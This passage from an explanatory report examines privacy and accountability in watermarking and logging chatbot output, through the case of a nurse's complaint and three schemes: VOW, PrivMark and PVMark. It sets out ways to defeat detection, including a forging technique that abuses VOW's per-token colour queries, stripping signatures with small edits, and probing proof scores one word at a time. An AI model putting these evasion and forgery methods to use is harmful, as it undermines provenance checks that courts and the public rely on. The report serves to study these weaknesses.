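The prototype is also slow. On a laptop, adding an entry took a little over a second, and indexing it took between about 6 and 18 seconds. At 6 seconds each, one machine could index 14,400 answers a day, compared with 8 million in the paper's example. Some searches took around two minutes. A version held in memory, without protection against tampering, needed less than a tenth of a second for either task. The researchers attribute the delays to the software they built on and point to faster designs in messaging apps.

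#### What a search gives away

| Part of the entry | Who can read it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the answer | Anyone who finds the entry | Whether a particular text came from a chatbot, and perhaps the text itself |
| Place in the log | Anyone who finds the entry | Roughly when the provider produced the answer |
| Sealed details | The provider, and anyone it opens them for | Who asked, and for what |

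The fingerprint is the biggest privacy problem. Brimhall and colleagues found that they could reconstruct text from the vectors with high accuracy. The fingerprint keeps only part of the information in the vectors, but they accept that someone might be able to reverse it too. They consider the risk tolerable because the log hides the user's details. Hiding those details does little to protect the nurse if the answer itself ends with her name, or describes an incident that only three people saw. The log would also contain drafts she decided not to post.

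A search also returns other people's entries. With 8 million answers a day spread evenly across the addresses, the researchers expect a query to return about 60 entries for each day of the log, or 21,900 for a year, before further filtering. An investigator can also request all entries from a certain period. The complaint describes a shift on 20 May, so the hospital would know to start with that date.

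The sealed details are safer, but not completely safe. The researchers suggest that a provider could prove, without opening an envelope, that it contains none of the names on a list. This could clear an innocent nurse, but it could also identify the guilty one, since clearing 39 of the ward's 40 nurses would leave only one suspect.

### Whether a searchable log helps the person who used the model

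A public log would help the nurse most if she wrote the complaint herself. A manager might paste the published complaint into a chatbot and then claim that a machine wrote it. The matching log entry would be dated after her post, and its sealed details would identify the manager's account. If she can prove when she posted the complaint, she can use the dates to refute the claim. With private records, she would have to persuade the provider to check them.

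It might also help in the dispute about the wrong drug dose. The fingerprint can't settle that dispute, because two complaints that differ only in the dose have nearly the same meaning. But the provider can also seal an ordinary hash of the exact prompt and answer. The nurse could then show her saved chat to a court, which could check it against the log without relying on the provider's honesty after the event. This would make up for the main weakness of an exported chat, which is that she could have edited it.

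The log is worse than a private database for a nurse who did use the chatbot and wants to keep that quiet. The hospital could search the log for her complaint, or search for other people's drafts by making up complaints. If several providers shared one log, as Brimhall and colleagues propose, the hospital wouldn't need to guess which chatbot she had used. The provider could refuse to open the envelope, but the hospital would still learn that a chatbot had probably written the text. The researchers consider this acceptable because a watermark reveals the same thing, but the hospital can't run the test for Claude's watermark.

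Their system restricts strangers somewhat by requiring strict limits on searches and close monitoring of searchers, since anyone with unlimited access could rewrite a text until the search no longer found it. But someone must then decide who may search and track what they look for, which brings back much of the central control that a public log was supposed to replace.

Deletion is also difficult, because the log is designed so that nobody can remove an entry without breaking it. If the nurse deletes her chat, the provider can destroy the contents of the envelope and the random number so that nobody can open it, but the fingerprint stays in the log. The EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to delete logged outputs once they have served their purpose, and a permanent fingerprint that might reveal the text would be hard to reconcile with that.

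### Whether public verification solves the privacy problem

Fairoze and colleagues say that their scheme resolves both of their objections to private detection: the lack of privacy and the conflict of interest. A public key does solve the privacy problem for someone who wants to test a confidential text, because the check runs on that person's own computer and the provider never learns of it.

The nurse benefits in the same way while editing. She can check at home whether the mark is gone from her draft, and she doesn't have to work for a newspaper or a university to get access.

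Once she posts the complaint, other people do the checking, and their privacy is separate from hers. The hospital can run the test as easily as she can. At 0.01 seconds per text, it could check a million unedited posts in less than three hours, and no provider could limit the number of checks or notice them.

A valid signature would also be much stronger evidence than a statistical score, because an unmarked text has practically no chance of containing one by accident. That protects people who write without a chatbot. But someone whose text does contain a valid signature can't plausibly blame a false positive. She could correctly point out that forgers can reuse signatures, but that would probably sound like an excuse.

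This exposure is uneven because anyone who knows about the signature can remove it by changing a word or two. The signature would mainly expose people who paste an answer without editing it, or who have never heard of watermarks. A student who wants to cheat would quickly learn to remove it, but a nurse in a hurry might not.

#### If the public mark identifies an account

The public mark described so far shows only which provider produced the text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains how to use simpler marks to build ones that carry a message or distinguish between users. If the simpler mark is the one by Fairoze and colleagues, anyone can read the resulting mark.

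This would endanger the nurse even if only the provider knew which number belonged to which account. The hospital could compare the number in the anonymous complaint with the numbers in emails that staff had drafted with the same chatbot and sent under their own names. One match would identify her, without a subpoena or any help from the provider. If only the provider could read the individual marks, the hospital would at least need its cooperation.

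Public checking doesn't let users rule out a hidden mark made with a second key either. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that only an independent audit of how a provider manages and assigns its keys can show whether its marks trace users.

#### What happens to the conflict of interest

A court that finds a valid signature doesn't have to trust the provider's detector, because it can ask any expert to examine the text. It still has to consider whether somebody reused the signature.

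A missing signature doesn't show that a text came from somewhere else. The signature disappears when someone corrects a typo, a short answer never has one, and the provider decides whether to run the signing software at all. Fairoze and colleagues are therefore far too generous to the provider when they suggest that it could use its signatures to refute accusations, on the principle that it shouldn't be accountable for content without its watermark. In the dispute about the drug dose, the provider could point to the missing signature and deny that Claude had any part in writing the text, and the court would be no better able to contradict it than before.

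#### The records stay where they are

Public verification doesn't stop the provider from saving the nurse's text with her account, and the police can demand that record whether or not they have a public key. It makes their work slightly easier, since they can find out which company to approach without asking any provider.

A waterlog goes further, because the provider can open the sealed details only if it has kept them. To offer that service, a company would have to store the prompts and account names that a zero-retention agreement is meant to keep off its servers. It could leave the sealed details blank for customers with such an agreement, but the log would still contain fingerprints of their answers, and anyone with access could search it. If a court ordered the provider to open the nurse's sealed details, the provider could prove that the account named in them was the right one.

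## Checking a text without showing it to the provider or trusting its verdict

With a public signature, the nurse could check her complaint at home, but the signatures that researchers have tested need around 1,000 tokens and break when someone corrects a typo. Secret-key watermarks like Claude's work on shorter texts and usually survive light editing, but to check for one, she would have to send the complaint to the provider and trust its answer. Fu and colleagues argue that a journalist, a court or an auditor should be able to check a watermark without sending the text back to the provider.

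Signatories to the EU's Code are supposed to delete a submitted text after the test, but the nurse can't check whether they do, or whether a provider with a stake in the result ran the test properly. Cryptographic tools exist for both problems, and three research teams applied them to text watermarks in 2025 and 2026.

### Secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined inputs without showing each other those inputs. Suppose three nurses want to know their total overtime for the month without revealing their individual hours. The first worked 12 hours. She splits this into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12, such as 40, −55 and 27, keeps one and gives each colleague one of the others. Her colleagues do the same with their hours. Each nurse then adds up the three numbers she holds and announces the sum,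 and the three sums add up to the total. A colleague who holds only the −55 can't tell that the first nurse worked 12 hours.

Addition is easy because each nurse can do her part alone, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages. A language model performs an enormous number of multiplications, so running one with secure computation can be very slow.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the nurse wants to convince a colour-blind colleague that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So 20 right answers convince him that the colours differ, without revealing which ball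 is which colour.

In watermark detection, the provider keeps its key secret and proves that it used this key correctly. It first has to publish a commitment, a code computed from the key that doesn't reveal it, so that it can't choose a convenient key afterwards. The proof can be a small file that anyone can check later, so the two sides don't have to question each other directly.

### VOW, a test that the user and the provider run together

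*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test between the person who has the text and the provider that has the key. It starts from the red-green scheme but assigns colours differently. A keyed function turns each token, together with the two before it, into a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if the number is below 0.5. The software can therefore find one token's colour without rebuilding a list of the whole vocabulary, which would take a lot of computation to do in secret.

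Before it marks any text, the provider publishes a signed setup record. This contains a public key that corresponds to the secret one, the exact rules of the test, and a description of the outputs the provider promises to mark. The test then works as follows:

1. The nurse's software cuts the complaint into overlapping groups of three tokens, such as "raise a concern" and "a concern about", and drops repeats. A 500-token text has at most 498 groups.
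2. It converts each group into a number, disguises the number and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider's server applies the secret key to every disguised number and returns the results with a single proof for the whole batch.
4. The nurse's software checks the proof against the public key and stops if it fails.
5. It removes the disguise, works out the colour of each group, counts the green ones and calculates the result.

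The nurse's software disguises a group of tokens by turning it into a number and raising that number to a random power. Suppose the number is 5 and the power is 3. The software sends 5³, which is 125. If the provider's key is 2, the server squares 125 and returns 15,625. The software takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5², the answer the server would have given for the undisguised 5. With numbers this small, each side could guess the other's secret. VOW uses enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the key and a disguised number is equally likely to have come from any group of tokens.

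The provider learns how many different groups the text contains, which roughly reveals its length. It can also see which account sent the request and when. It doesn't learn the wording or the result, because the nurse's software does the final calculation. The nurse learns the colour of every group and the result, but not the key. The provider can refuse to answer, but her software would almost certainly detect a false answer.

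#### Speed, accuracy and cost

Testing a 500-token text took 0.06 seconds of computing, not counting the time to send the data. The two sides exchange about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains, or roughly 34 kilobytes for a 2,500-character complaint.

Luan and colleagues set the test to flag one unmarked text in 100,000. In a trial with a million unmarked texts, it flagged six. It found the watermark in 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of marked 200-token texts, so the nurse's complaint is easily long enough to test.

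However, VOW detected fewer than one in ten watermarked texts after another model had paraphrased them, even when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100. Replacing a single word changes up to three groups, because each group contains a token and the two before it.

Most of the burden of VOW falls on the provider. When a small model wrote 32 texts at once, the average time per token rose from 33 milliseconds to between 60 and 88, depending on the settings. The share of school maths problems it solved fell from 81.1% to 78.0%, and its success rate on programming tasks fell from 54.9% to 50.0%. The two ordinary red-green watermarks in the same test lowered the scores more, but Claude's watermark is a different kind, which preserves the model's probabilities on average. VOW works only with red-green watermarks for now, so Anthropic couldn't simply add it to Claude's.

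#### A record that a court can check

The nurse's software can save the exchange to a file. If she later gives a court the file and the complaint, an expert can recompute the result using the provider's published setup record. The provider doesn't have to take part, and it can't withdraw an answer it has already given.

The file proves only the test's result on the text the court receives. Someone who wants a negative result could test a short excerpt, and someone who wants a positive result could try several of the provider's setup records and show only the one that gave it. Luan and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the text and the setup record before the test.

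A correct result also depends on the provider marking its output as promised. If the provider used a different key for the nurse's draft, or no key, the test would correctly show no mark from the published key. An auditor could check for this by generating a sample of texts that the provider promised to mark and testing them.

#### Why a provider might not want to offer it

VOW gives users the colour of individual tokens, the kind of detail that Milis and colleagues advised against releasing to the public. Luan and colleagues show how a forger could use it. The forger runs a small model on their own computer to get the two most likely next tokens. They ask the provider for the colour of the first, keep it if it is green and otherwise take the second. About three quarters of the tokens are then green, because both candidates are red only a quarter of the time. All 1,000 forgeries written this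 way tested positive. Each had 300 groups and needed about 450 queries.

A provider that can read the submitted texts might notice someone sending hundreds of variations on one sentence. With VOW, the disguise hides this pattern, so the provider can only limit the number of requests. At ten requests a day, a forger who sent one query per request would need about six weeks to write such a text. But a request as large as the nurse's can hold 498 queries, and testing every combination of two candidates for each of the next seven tokens takes 254. The forger would then need only 43 requests and could finish in five days.

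The disguise also prevents the provider from enforcing rules about whose writing people may test. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that examine documents they already hold, such as internal reports. A hospital with access could claim to be checking its own reports but test staff emails or the nurse's complaint instead, and the provider couldn't tell.

### PrivMark, which splits the text between three servers

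*PrivMark* (Fargues, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses secure computation among three servers. The method resembles the overtime example, except that each server holds two of the three pieces of every number, so any two servers can recover the number but one alone can't. The security guarantee therefore holds only if no more than one server's operator tries to learn the others' secrets, and all three servers follow the procedure. If the provider ran all of them, the nurse would gain nothing. It would be more credible for the provider, a university and a consumer group to run one server each.

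PrivMark uses a different kind of watermark, PostMark, which works with whole words. After the model writes an answer, the software uses a secret table to choose words that suit the answer's meaning, and a language model rewrites the answer to include them. The rewrite adds 12 words for every 100 in the original. The software counts a text as watermarked if more than 45% of the chosen words, or close synonyms, appear in it.

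The checker has to supply both the text and the list of chosen words. The nurse wouldn't have that list unless the provider had given it to her with the draft. If the provider kept a list for every answer instead, it would have another set of records about its users' texts.

The published procedure also gives one of the three parties the whole text at the start. To keep the complaint private, the nurse would have to run that party's server herself or have her software split the text before sending it.

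#### An hour for one test

Without protection, the test took 1.17 seconds. With protection, it took 172 seconds when all three parties were on one machine and 4,037 seconds (about 67 minutes) on a simulated long-distance network, where the parties exchanged nearly 27 gigabytes of data. Adding the watermark was even slower. The rewriting step didn't finish within an hour on that network, even with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and only 50 tokens of input.

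PrivMark's watermark held up much better against paraphrasing than VOW's. In a test with about 70 examples, PrivMark recognised every unedited text and 91.2% of the paraphrased ones, but it also flagged 13.2% of unrelated texts. The unprotected version made the same errors, so they come from the watermark and not the secure computation. The wrongly flagged texts were on other subjects. Another nurse's complaint about staffing would probably share more of the chosen words, so the risk of a false match could be higher.

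Fargues and colleagues don't include a proof that the servers did their work correctly, so if a server cheated, the nurse could get a wrong answer without knowing it. PrivMark therefore addresses the privacy of her text, but she still has to trust the result.

### PVMark, which proves the result but shows the text

By contrast, *PVMark* keeps only the key secret, so the provider and anyone who checks the proof can see the complaint. The provider publishes a commitment to its key in advance. When it later tests a text, it releases the number of green tokens with a zero-knowledge proof that this number is correct for that text and that key. A court can then calculate the score itself. The provider would not have to expose its key to convince a court, and it could not invent a negative result to protect itself.

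The researchers adapted PVMark to the red-green scheme and to SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark. Since the detector repeats the same steps for every token, their fastest version folds many checks into one and proves the combined check. These are the approximate times for preparing and producing a proof on a powerful server:

| Length of text | Red-green scheme | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
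| 200 tokens | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 2,000 tokens | 30 seconds | 175 seconds |

Checking a proof took less than two seconds. For a 200-token text with the red-green watermark, the proof file was between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes, depending on the proof system. This is practical for a legal dispute, but a service that tests millions of texts a day would need a lot of computing power.

A provider can't add PVMark to text it has already marked with an ordinary watermark, because the model has to use different random number functions while it writes. The researchers replaced the usual functions because proofs about them take a great deal of computation. They report that the change has almost no effect on detection, text quality or resistance to editing.

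The proof reveals the exact number of green tokens. Someone who could request proofs freely could change one word at a time and see whether the number rises or falls, much as attackers did with p-values in the tests by Milis and colleagues. It would be safer to provide proofs only when someone disputes a result.

In the dispute about the wrong drug dose, a proof would show that Anthropic reported the score honestly, but it wouldn't rule out that Claude changed the dose, because a light edit may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

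PVMark can also make a watermark more dangerous for users. The researchers produced proofs for a watermark that carries a 24-bit message, enough to distinguish nearly 17 million accounts. If a provider put account numbers in its watermark, it could prove to the hospital's lawyers that the complaint contained the nurse's number, without revealing the key.

### How the three methods compare

| | VOW | PrivMark | PVMark |
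|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the text during the test** | Only the person checking it | The party that submits it; the others hold pieces | The provider and everyone who checks the proof |
| **Who must be trusted** | The provider, to have marked its output as promised | All three servers to follow the procedure, and at least two not to pool their data | The provider, to have marked its output as promised and to keep the text confidential |
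| **What is proved** | The provider used the published key for every answer | Nothing | The number of green tokens is correct for the committed key |
| **Cost of a test** | 0.06 seconds and about 34 kilobytes for 500 tokens | 3 to 67 minutes and 27 gigabytes | 16 to 32 seconds for 200 tokens, and under 2 seconds to check |

No provider appears to have deployed any of these methods for text. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reported on 20 November that most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark. Solberg (2025), in *Provable Watermark Extraction*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to an image watermark developed by Meta, but this was a research project, not a Meta service.

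VOW is the closest to practical use. Its disguised queries follow a published internet specification, and Privacy Pass, which lets people get past website challenges anonymously, already uses the same technique. The main obstacles are that a provider would have to adopt a suitable watermark and accept the risk of forgery.

### The nurse tests her complaint before posting it

Suppose the nurse's provider offered VOW to everyone. She has edited the chatbot's draft and wants to know whether the hospital could still get a positive result. Her software sends the disguised numbers and gets an answer within seconds. If the complaint has 498 groups, just under 300 green ones are enough for a positive result. If 400 are green and she keeps the total the same, she has to turn a little over 100 of them red to avoid a positive result. Her software can show her which sentences contain the most green groups.

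The provider would still know that her account had tested a text with 498 groups at 21:10. If the complaint appeared online at 21:30 and also had 498 groups, the provider could guess that she had posted it. Her software could hide the length by adding made-up groups. The saved exchange would then no longer match the text exactly, so it would fail a court expert's check, but she doesn't need a court record to edit a draft. She could also ask her union to run the test through its own account.

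The provider may have her first draft on file, but it doesn't have the version she edited on her own computer. If she submitted that version for an ordinary test and the provider kept it, the provider would have an exact copy of the complaint, linked to her account and dated just before she posted it. That copy would make it easy to match the posted complaint to her, even though extensive editing might have defeated a search of the provider's earlier records. VOW lets her test the text without giving the provider a copy.

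VOW can't remove any copy the provider stored when its model wrote the draft, and matching the text to that copy could still identify the user's account. PrivMark and PVMark have the same limit because they protect only the watermark test, not the conversation that produced the text.

Private checking therefore protects the nurse best if the provider never stored the draft or has since deleted it. It also helps people who check a text they didn't get from the chatbot themselves. If the nurse gave her complaint to a journalist, the journalist could use VOW to test it without giving the provider an unpublished document to look for in its records. But once the newspaper printed the complaint, the provider could search its records for the published text.
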